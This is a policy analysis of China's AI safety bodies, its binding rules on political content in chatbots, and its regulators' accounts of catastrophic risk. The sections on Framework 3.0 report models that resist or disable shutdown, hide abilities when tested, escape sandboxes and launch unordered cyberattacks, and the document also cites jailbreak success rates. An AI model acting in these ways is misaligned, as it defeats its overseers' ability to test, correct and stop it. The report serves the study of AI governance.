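# Chinese AI Safety Institutions and the Prospects for International AI Red Lines

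## What is an AI red line, and who decides on AI safety in China?

An AI red line is a capability, behaviour or use of artificial intelligence that must not be allowed, whatever the benefit. It becomes an international red line when states agree on it. The idea appeals to scientists and some governments because a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the strongest AI systems, but a serious failure could harm people anywhere. A limit that China did not accept would therefore offer little protection.

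Chinese officials fear losing control of AI as much as other governments do, although China's binding AI rules have mostly had a different purpose. Companies in China must register and test their AI models before the public can use them, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that the wish to control politically sensitive content has done most to drive the country's binding rules. China can therefore seem an awkward partner for an agreement on red lines, since few other governments would sign one to protect the official values of the Chinese Communist Party. The shared fear appears in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), guidance from the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It includes industry reports of models that refused an order to shut down and disabled the script that would have stopped them, and of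 models that hid their abilities once they detected a test. It adds that AI which improves itself may outrun human foresight and control. President Xi (2026), in *Full text*, the official English version of his July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to ensure that AI is "always under human control".

Whether states can agree on the second worry while they disagree about the first depends a good deal on exactly what a red line forbids and which Chinese body is speaking.

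### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models and the agents that developers build on them. An agent is a program that lets a model carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm that is hard to reverse, caused by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, large cyberattacks, or AI that escapes human control.

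Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. This broad definition covers everything from a model that ignores one order to a model that nobody can switch off. Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, has proposed a scale from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. The refused shutdowns that TC260 describes would presumably be near the mild end.

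Ideological risk is the risk, as the Chinese state sees it, that AI output harms Party rule, official values or social order. The Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, recently described this risk, writing that hostile forces use generative AI to spread political rumours cheaply and in bulk. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes his conclusion that this threatens China's "political, institutional and ideological security". The longer Chinese extract in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) lists six concerns, without a separate heading for loss of control. They are, in order, political security, cyberattack (his examples are the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber), espionage, technological monopoly, social governance and war.

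Red lines differ in what they forbid. A capability red line forbids any model that can do a specified thing, such as guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Developers check for this with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do the harmful thing or help someone do it. Crossing such a line is especially hard to reverse if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Users can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards, as TC260 points out, and no developer can repair every copy.

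A red line on behaviour concerns what an AI system does when it runs, such as disabling its own shutdown mechanism. Many models can write code that disables a script, so testing for that ability doesn't show whether a model would cross the line. Testers have to find out whether the model actually disables its shutdown mechanism, including when it has no sign that anyone is watching.

A red line on use restricts what people do with AI. In November 2024, for example, Xi and the American president, Joe Biden, agreed that AI should not have control of nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that favours such agreements, lists this commitment among its evidence. The commitment applies to weak and strong models alike, and examining a model could not show whether an army has kept it. Verification, or how one party to an agreement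 checks that another is keeping it, therefore has to take a different form for each sort of red line.

A yellow line is an early-warning threshold that sits below a red line and triggers stronger safeguards. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of institutions that presents itself as China's AI safety institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the association's founding document similarly calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks.

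### Two words that mislead in translation

Chinese officials use "red line" (红线, *hongxian*) much more freely than foreign AI scientists do. Planners use it for the minimum area of farmland, and regulators use it for ordinary prohibitions. Officials use "bottom line" (底线, *dixian*) similarly. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *源清流清乾坤朗* (2026), an article on cleaning up the internet, uses it for the limits officials should set on online disorder, including rumour, fraud, abuse and pornography. Xi's sentence about human control uses the same word. The official translation has "line of security", but the Chinese wording, which Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) quotes, is *anquan dixian*, a bottom line of *anquan*. Readers therefore cannot tell from "red line" or "bottom line" alone whether a Chinese document is about losing control of an AI model or about indecent content online.

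*Anquan* (安全) is the harder of the two terms to translate because it covers both safety (no accidents) and security (no attacks or threats to the state). The English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) uses "safety and security risks". The headings in version 3.0 (2026) use "safety risks", although the same word is translated as "security" in the committee's own English name. Xi's translators wrote "secure and controllable" in one passage and "safe, secure and controllable" in another.

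The "security" in Chen's "ideological security" is also *anquan*. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a TC260 standard for testing the *anquan* of what chatbots write, in which one procedure covers bias, privacy violations and political control of content. So a Chinese company whose model has passed its "safety" tests may have shown mainly that the model answers political questions acceptably. But in the passages on refused shutdowns, *anquan* means roughly what an English-speaking engineer would mean by safety, so reading every mention of the word as censorship would wrongly dismiss them.

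### Who can bind, who can advise and who can only speak

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has written the fullest public account of China's AI safety institutions. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, he cautions that outsiders find the internal politics very hard to follow and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

The Party centre, meaning the top leaders and the commissions through which they work, can bind everyone, but it seldom writes technical requirements. Sheehan finds that almost all of China's AI regulations come from the ministries and agencies below it, while the big development plans come from the State Council, China's cabinet. The centre supplies direction and approval. For example, Xi's July sentence about laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response appears almost word for word among the principles of Framework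 3.0, which TC260 released in September. Officials treat such a speech as an order to write requirements that companies can be held to, since the speech itself contains none.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public AI services, has the power to bind companies and regularly uses it. It has led the work of writing and enforcing the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. It also serves as the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, which gives it a short route to China's top leaders. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought the CAC's lead might weaken once regulation moved beyond online content, its core competence. That has not happened so far. According to Sheehan, the CAC and the bodies under it have extended their work over roughly the past two years to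 psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of agents.

TC260 drafts national standards and works on AI under the CAC's guidance. It has no authority to bind anyone, but the CAC applies its standards when testing companies' models. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 brought in research institutes, companies and the CAC's own data and technology centre for Framework 3.0. It also has a new working group on AI *anquan*, WG9, which Sheehan expects to become important for frontier risks.

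Official language on who governs online content differs slightly from that on AI safety. For content, the Cyberspace Administration of China still repeats Xi's 2018 formula, in which Party committees lead, government manages, companies do their duty and the public supervises. For Framework 3.0, CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) gives a formula that begins with government supervision, assigns companies the main responsibility, ends with international cooperation and does not mention Party committees. Slogans are weak evidence, and the Party leads the regulators in either case, but the wording would fit a leadership that regards content as its own affair and technical risk as something it can discuss with foreigners.

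Three ministries share the rest of the policy work:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) can bind companies. It co-signs the CAC's AI rules, and it took the lead when mandatory ethics reviews of science and technology became a regulation in 2025.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology mostly advises and funds. Since 2023 it has been the office of a Party commission on science, so it can tell the leadership where AI is heading, but it has little direct part in domestic AI regulation.
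- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, can bind through the rules it co-signs. The leadership reportedly also asked it to coordinate AI policy across government after ChatGPT appeared, an assignment that no one has made public.

The Ministry of State Security's role is harder to define. Sheehan describes it as a foreign intelligence service that takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities, and he does not list it among the bodies that write AI rules. Its power over companies comes from state-security law. On AI policy, it advises and warns, as Chen did in the CAC's magazine.

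None of the remaining bodies can impose binding rules on developers. State think tanks give advice, and companies take the advice of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), inside MIIT, seriously because it evaluates AI models and leads an industry alliance. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that one major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control but ranked the problem a medium-to-low priority because it looked unlikely in the near term. State-backed laboratories, chiefly Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), build models and publish research, and can draw on that work to give advice. CnAISDA, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates to February 2025, brings together several of these institutions and for now mostly represents China abroad.

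Companies can bind only themselves, through voluntary promises. But Alibaba and Huawei, among others, helped with Framework 2.0, so they had a say in guidance that may later bind them. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, has no official power, but it can advise and speak, and does so with some effect. For example, it wrote a risk management framework for frontier AI with Shanghai AI Lab.

### How much force a document has

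A warning about AI can appear in a law, a departmental rule, a national standard or a guidance framework, in roughly descending order of practical weight.

The National People's Congress or its standing committee passes laws, which bind everyone. China has no general AI law. The amended Cybersecurity Law now addresses AI, according to Xinhua. Scholars have also drafted two broader bills, but these have no legal effect, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the ministries issue departmental rules, often jointly. These rules bind the companies within their scope as long as they don't contradict a law. Most of China's AI regulation consists of departmental rules that each cover one technology.

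National standards supply the technical detail. Some are mandatory. Many are formally recommendations, but these become binding in practice when a regulator uses them to decide whether a model may go on sale. Guidance frameworks are not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that companies follow Framework 3.0 because supervisors can measure them against it.

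Guidance can also become binding. Sheehan and Singer expect this to happen much faster in China than in the United States with its own voluntary risk framework. TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out Framework 1.0 four months after the framework itself. Ten days after Framework 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

But content can be dropped as a document gains authority. An early draft of TC260's standard for chatbot output mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. IAPS found that when the committee began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, the first draft left those risks out. Regulators were already enforcing the part that contained the political tests. This is one case, and it predates the most recent frameworks, but it is a reason to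 check what kind of document any Chinese statement on catastrophic risk appears in.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I, and unofficial talks between experts who do not represent their governments Track II. Only Track I talks can commit a state. The United States and China held a Track I meeting on AI in 2024. The foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, which also included the science, planning and industry ministries, the CAC and the Party's foreign affairs commission. After President Trump met Xi in mid-May 2026, the two sides announced a new government dialogue on AI. The best-known Track II series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists have issued joint warnings and BAAI has been closely involved.

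Sheehan observes that the Chinese experts best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power at home, while those with power often lack the experience or inclination to talk. This makes it harder to agree on a red line. The CAC is the clearest example. Sheehan considers it the best counterpart for discussing mandatory tests of frontier models, perhaps as the head of a working group. But it is an inward-looking Party body with a background in content and ideology, and as far as he knows, it has little experience discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials.

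## How do China's binding rules control political content?

China controls what chatbots write about politics mainly by making companies test them before public release. The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other central government agencies issued in July 2023. The measures apply to anyone who offers the mainland public a service that generates text, images, audio or video. They exempt companies, universities and laboratories that build or use a model without offering it to the public. A developer's duties therefore depend on whether the public can use its model, not on how capable the model is.

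Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, among other things. They also bear the legal responsibility of a content producer, so they are liable for banned output much as if their own staff had written it.

The measures contain no pass marks. TC260, the committee for cybersecurity standards, set them in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard based on it, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps most of the earlier figures. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, which have to pass the tests, helped draft the national standard, as did a research institute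 of the Ministry of Public Security.

### From training data to public release

A company in Beijing that wants to launch a general chatbot must first screen its training data. Before collecting data from a website or dataset, staff check a random sample, and they may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". That phrase covers 29 of the 31 risks in the standard, including inciting subversion and breaching privacy. Staff sample the data again after collection, with the same limit.

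The company must then filter all the remaining data using keywords, classification models, and manual spot checks. Assessors inspect at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. They also run software over at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean. If the filters remove most discussion of an event, the model will have less information about it, even if nobody trains it to avoid the subject.

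The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. It needs at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks related to socialist values, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums add up to only 2,500, so the company chooses most of the list itself.

The company then builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every risk and every language the chatbot supports, and updates it monthly. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each risk to do with values or discrimination and at least 20 on each of the others. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and check the answers, once by hand and once with software. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, and there is no separate pass mark for politics.

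The rules set stricter limits on refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and assessors test it on at least 300 of each. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, national image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as less sensitive subjects such as geography and health.

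A chatbot that avoided every question about China would fail this test. The questions it should answer presumably include how the National People's Congress works, and those it should refuse include a request for a pamphlet urging people to overthrow the socialist system. If a question is about a historical event that officials prefer not to discuss, the company has to judge for itself which set it belongs in.

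The 2025 standard puts the refusal rates and the sizes of the keyword list and question banks in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text contains the 5% limit on data sources, the 90% pass mark and the general duty to refuse some questions and answer the rest. So a company has somewhat more freedom over how it tests than over the result it must reach.

A company whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. The phrase is broad enough to cover almost any popular chatbot. Under TC260-003, the company may assess itself or hire an outside assessor. It marks each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", attaches evidence and submits the report when it files. A company that misses a requirement can explain what it has done instead, or how it plans to comply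 later.

If the company assesses itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign the report. Regulators use "filing" to decide whether a model may go on sale, not just to be notified about it.

After launch, the company must monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter banned material. TC260-003 set the threshold at three times in a row or five times in a day, while under the 2025 standard each company sets its own and announces it. A company that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. It must also report users who use the chatbot for illegal activities. Even a model that runs on a user's own phone needs a keyword filter and a log of safety events.

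### What the standard treats as a risk

The 31 risks fall into five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Subversion; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism and social instability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence or pornography; false and harmful information; other content that the law prohibits |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other |
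| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Physical or mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other |
| Reliability in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless output in fields such as medicine, finance and critical infrastructure |

Eight risks concern politics and values, and 21 concern discrimination, commerce or individual rights. Only the first three of the eight are plainly about protecting the political order. Many democracies also restrict incitement to terrorism or ethnic hatred, although few would make a chatbot's developer test for it before launch. The count understates the weight of politics, because each risk in the politics and values group requires twice as many keywords as each type of discrimination, and the questions a chatbot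 must refuse have to cover only these two groups.

None of the 31 is about catastrophic harm. A request for help with a biological weapon might count as a danger to national security, as terrorism or as a danger to someone's health, but a company could build a complete question bank without including one.

TC260-003 warns about long-term risks. The warning also mentions malware and AI that copies or modifies itself, but TC260 included no test for these risks. Both the first draft and the final version of the national standard omit the warning, although the more recent Framework 3.0 covers such dangers again.

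### What a company can lose

Regulators can inspect a provider at any stage and require it to explain where its training data came from, how staff labelled the data and how the algorithm works. If the provider breaks the measures, regulators apply the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. If those laws set no penalty for the violation, regulators can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Some violations can lead to criminal charges. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which in practice would mean blocking it.

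The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, raised the fines. In *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, a state newspaper article, law scholar Zou Xuegeng (2026) gives the maximum as 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million yuan for the staff directly responsible. Those figures apply when a network operator neglects its security duties and the consequences are especially grave, so one bad answer about politics would be unlikely to qualify.

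For a large developer, suspension is the more serious threat. More than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026, and a company whose chatbot goes offline or launches late risks losing users to a rival. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2025 standard, doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's more demanding provisions while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. The published penalties do not settle whether they can, because they do not show how often regulators impose them.

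### What tests of Chinese models have found

Researchers outside the filing system have measured how Chinese models handle political subjects, and the results depend heavily on which questions they ask. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested several models every two weeks from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused more often (3.9%) and GPT-5 less often (1.2%).

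DeepSeek looks unremarkable on those averages, but it had a strong pattern of refusals on topics that are sensitive in China. The topics it refused most often were freedom of speech and liberalism in English, and the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule in Chinese.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) looked directly at that pattern. Its subtitle refers to "authoritarian information control", so the study was designed to find political control and was not a sample of everyday use. It compared how often four Chinese models explicitly refused English requests about China and about foreign subjects:

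| Model | Refused, China | Refused, foreign subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 98.6% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 84.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 70.8% | 12.5% |

General caution cannot explain these gaps, because a model that was only being cautious would refuse both kinds of request at similar rates. Doubao comes closest to this pattern, since it also refused most requests about other countries.

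The same study then tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Among requests that the Chinese models had first refused, jailbreaks succeeded in 74.5% of cases in English and 65.9% in Chinese. The rates for the American models were lower, at 40.7% in English and 52.1% in Chinese, although the older GPT-4o had a rate of 81.4% in English. The high rates for the Chinese models suggest that much of the sensitive material remained in the training data after screening, and that the models have learned only to withhold it.

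Some of the control also lies outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit in February and March 2025 in which researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics. In some cases DeepSeek's online service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. This filter is probably part of the company's service, so it would not affect a downloaded copy of the model.

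The American government has also tested Chinese models, though it has a more obvious interest in the result. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models tested for comparison. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for exactly this kind of evaluation, and the Commerce Department also promotes American AI exports. Still, CAISI's measure counts answers that repeat the official line, which a count of refusals misses.

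It is hard to say how much of this behaviour comes from the standard. A model trained on the Chinese internet, which officials censor, would absorb some official views even without a pre-release test, and a cautious company may censor more than regulators require. Still, the behaviour is consistent with the rules, which reward silence on some subjects and acceptable answers on others.

The effects also reach people outside China. Wang (2026) warns in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that the controls spread as other countries adopt Chinese models. Wang wrote the analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank critical of Beijing. The refusals in English are consistent with that warning. But developers abroad can retrain an open-weight model, and the jailbreak results suggest that its refusals are not deeply ingrained.

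### A binding rule on emotional companions

Some of the CAC's binding rules cover subjects other than politics. On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. The regulation took effect on 15 July. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (AI Safety in China newsletter, 2026) compares the final text with the December 2025 draft.

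The regulation covers services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", but not tools such as tutoring bots. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners, virtual family members or other intimate relationships. They need a parent's consent for users under 14 and must build separate modes for different age groups. If a user seems at risk of suicide, the provider must intervene, help the person and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

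The draft was stricter on that last point and required a human to take over the conversation. Officials dropped this requirement, which would have been expensive for services with millions of users, and narrowed the range of products the regulation covers, but they strengthened the protection of children. The CAC can evidently write enforceable duties about psychological harm, and adjust them to what companies can manage, when the danger has little to do with the Party's authority.

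### The security minister's essay

Chen Yixin's essay on AI appeared on 13 September 2026 in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Political security comes first among its six risks. While the standard deals with what a company's own chatbot might write, Chen is worried about people who use AI to wage "public opinion war" and "cognitive war" against China with fake video, text and automated accounts. Pre-release tests in Beijing do little about that, because a hostile group abroad can use a foreign model or a downloaded one.

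Several other risks on Chen's list also come from abroad. Under espionage, he complains that Chinese users type sensitive information into foreign AI products. Under technological monopoly, he objects to countries that restrict exports in the name of national security, which is as much a complaint about trade policy as a danger of AI. A minister of state security would naturally put political security first, so the order of his list is weak evidence of how the rest of the government ranks the risks.

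The essay also does not argue for slowing down. Chen calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement" (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translated by Cowhig, 2026). *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) similarly reports the minister's warnings alongside China's refusal to slow its AI work.

According to China Daily, Chen called for stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and specific laws on the research, development, application and oversight of AI. A law on research and development could extend the binding rules to models the public cannot use, which the interim measures exempt.

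China's cabinet had already moved in a similar direction on 29 June, when it called for better rules on AI testing and certification at a meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang. The consultancy Trivium China concluded in *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) that Beijing was "getting ready to gate model releases". The cabinet spoke only of holding the "bottom line" on AI safety, which could mean testing for dangerous capabilities, political content or both.

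## How do Chinese regulators describe catastrophic risk?

The fullest official Chinese account of catastrophic AI risk is in voluntary guidance, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. TC260, the committee that sets the pass marks for chatbots, published version 1.0 in September 2024, 2.0 in September 2025 and 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Much of each edition is about everyday problems such as false answers, bias and leaked data. The passages on catastrophic risk are shorter, but they have become more specific each year, moving from what AI might do one day in the 2024 edition to what models had reportedly done in the 2026 edition.

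### How the warnings changed from 2024 to 2026

Framework 1.0 treated loss of control as a future possibility. It described a scenario in which AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, as summarised in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, credited this first edition with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks".

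Framework 2.0 added a step in which the AI's intelligence makes a sudden "leap", larger than anyone expects, before the AI starts gathering resources. Regulators could respond to gradual progress by tightening the rules after each warning sign, but a leap might leave them no time to do so. TC260 also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" a governing principle. An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the principle to threats to human survival and mentioned a scenario in which AI escapes human control.

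The three editions compare as follows. The entries for version 1.0 draw mainly on TC260's English text, which SESEC, a European standards office in China, reproduces in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024).

| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might copy itself and seek power | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence; proposes "circuit breakers" for emergencies | Describes models that resist shutdown or deceive testers; warns of AI that improves itself |
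| CBRN misuse | AI could help non-experts make or obtain weapons | Extremists could retrieve weapons knowledge; developers should keep it out of training data | The principles call for research on shared norms for catastrophic risk in general |
| Cyberattack | People could use AI to automate attacks | Keeps this concern | Adds agents that launch attacks nobody ordered |
| Open-weight models | No separate discussion | Flaws can spread to other models, and criminals can train malicious ones | Users can remove safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy |
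| Risk grading | A general call to classify and grade systems | Grades by use, intelligence and scale | Keeps these factors and calls for measures to match the grade |
| International rules | Seeks consensus on AI safety governance | Proposes cooperation such as sharing information about threats | Seeks norms on catastrophic risk and an early global framework |

The 2.0 passage on weapons refers to "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Here the phrase means that governments lose control over who has this knowledge, not that an AI system escapes. TC260 was particularly concerned about retrieval, in which a model looks up documents while it answers, because extremists could use it to find this knowledge.

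Sheehan and Singer read this passage as perhaps the most detailed official Chinese acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably gives it some dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and military uses. If training does have this effect, TC260's proposal to exclude sensitive data can reduce the danger but not eliminate it. A model trained without recipes for nerve agents may still contain a good deal of knowledge about chemistry, and filtering the training data doesn't prevent it from retrieving sensitive information later.

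The proposals on open-weight models were weaker still. Framework 2.0 contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks, but the only countermeasure Sheehan and Singer found was a call for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. In Framework 3.0, TC260 criticises the safeguards of both open and closed models. It objects that those of open models can be removed, and that those of closed models are designed by one company, hard for outsiders to audit and impossible for users to adjust.

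The best-known closed models are American, so criticizing them also suits China's commercial interests. But the criticism has some practical basis. When OpenAI agents escaped and carried out an intrusion in July 2026, the model-hosting company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to investigate. According to The Straits Times, more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the investigation.

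### Models that deceive their testers

TC260 includes its own English translation of Framework 3.0 after the Chinese text, starting on page 49. The translation calls the third main risk category "secondary" in one chapter heading and "derivative" in another, although the Chinese word is the same. Readers who search the English text for one term will miss passages that use the other.

In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn, optimise and improve themselves in a repeating cycle. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement, where each system helps build a better one. TC260 asks whether the speed and direction of the technology might outrun human control, without predicting that they will, and concludes that the question needs "attention and vigilance".

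The main text describes more plainly what can go wrong with a single model. To finish a task, the model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around security protections. It may also deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

A box beside this passage gives examples of models resisting shutdown and of models deliberately performing worse when they recognise a test. It also describes a model that, while trying to raise its test score, exploited a flaw in the test environment, broke out of isolation and intruded into real external systems. TC260 attributes the shutdown cases to industry reports and does not name a model or a laboratory, so readers cannot tell from the box alone how often such behaviour occurs or how artificial the tests were.

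The third case resembles the July intrusion, which American agents carried out. Chinese models have also got past such controls. The Straits Times reports that in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox, or isolated test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute.

TC260 lists these behaviours as "inherent" risks, in the same short list as false answers and prompt injection, and treats them as present defects in models. It puts the broader possibility that AI escapes human control altogether in its third category, with AI's effects on society, the environment and ethics. This division makes part of the loss-of-control problem more practical, because developers can start work on a defect now, while it is hard to know what to do about a distant possibility.

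TC260 warns that unexpected behaviour of this kind threatens people's ability to control or interrupt a system, as well as the validity of safety evaluations. China's pre-release test for chatbots relies on about a thousand answers from a model that presumably behaves the same way for assessors as for the public. If a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour, passing is much weaker evidence of how it will behave after release.

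### Attacks that nobody ordered

Cyberattack has its own heading in 3.0, which lists three dangers. First, attackers need less skill, because they can give orders in ordinary language and let AI carry out a complicated attack. They might even build cyberweapons that operate and spread by themselves. Second, defences fall behind, because many look for known patterns and an AI attacker can keep changing its methods. Third, TC260 says that countries are developing AI at different speeds, which upsets the balance of power in cyberspace. Chen Yixin's complaint about American models with strong hacking abilities reflects the same worry.

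The remaining danger is that an agent with a legitimate goal breaks the rules, forms the intention to attack and carries out the attack, without any human attacker. Suppose a company tells an agent to collect some figures, and the file it needs is on a protected server. Instead of asking for access, as a person would, the agent might look for a flaw in the server's security, because it has learned to finish tasks and has the tools to do so. TC260 thinks serious cases could cause large cyber incidents without warning.

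A second box gives reasons why this has become more likely. Models have become better at reasoning about code and planning long tasks, while users give agents access to networks, files and programs. If the limits on a model's behaviour, the isolation of its environment and live monitoring are all too weak, the model can act directly on faulty reasoning. TC260 notes that in research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks on their own and broken out of test environments.

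This is probably the most useful passage in 3.0 for drafting an international red line, because TC260 describes specific behaviour by an AI system and the harm does not depend on anyone's view of what speech should be permitted.

### Grading risks and managing agents

Framework 3.0 has three appendices, on grading risk, on agents and on the principles of trustworthy AI. According to the framework's principles, officials should grade a system's risk by where and how widely people use it and by how intelligent it is, then choose measures to suit the grade. For example, a chatbot that suggests recipes to a few hundred people would need little supervision, while an agent that helps run a power grid would need a great deal.

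SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the grading principles among the main changes in the second edition. The principles are meant mostly for regulators of particular industries, such as health or finance, to adapt to their own fields. Sheehan and Singer found the second edition fairly abstract and "a bit bureaucratic".

How officials weigh the three factors matters a good deal for frontier AI. A very capable model that only its developer's staff can use would rank high on intelligence but low on scale, yet it could still escape or attack outside systems. If officials gave the most weight to the number of users, the grading would have the same gap as the generative AI measures, which exempt models the public cannot use.

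The agent appendix is much longer, at nine pages, and sets out a framework for managing the risks of agents. The main text divides those risks into four groups:

- **Identity and permissions.** Someone steals an agent's credentials, or the agent has more access than its task requires.
- **Reasoning and planning.** The agent misunderstands what its user wants, drifts from the task or pursues a goal that an attacker has planted.
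- **Tools.** An attacker tampers with a tool or its output, and the agent trusts it.
- **Memory.** False information gets into the agent's long-term memory and distorts later decisions, or an attacker steals what the memory contains.

Most of these are familiar computer security problems. TC260 had already published a 90-page report on agents with a similar emphasis. AI Safety in China counted 11 threats in it, most of them near-term, such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use. But the report also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The same limits would help against an agent that resisted control, whatever the cause.

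The CAC has gone further than TC260 here. In May 2026, it and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers must improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour, intervene when it occurs and recover afterwards. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to The Straits Times.

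The Chinese word for "loss of control", *shikong* (失控), can refer to something much less serious than an AI system that nobody can stop. Framework 3.0 also uses it for one robot in a group that malfunctions and disrupts the others, as might happen in an automated warehouse. Counting how often the word appears in Chinese documents would therefore exaggerate official concern about AI escaping human control.

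### Illegal content and foreign export controls

The chapter of 3.0 that covers deceptive models also covers political content and trade disputes. Two of the "inherent" risks result in a model producing "illegal information". One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input to get past its safeguards. The other is unsuitable training data, which TC260 also blames for poor alignment with human values. "Illegal" here includes the political offences that the chatbot standard covers, such as inciting subversion.

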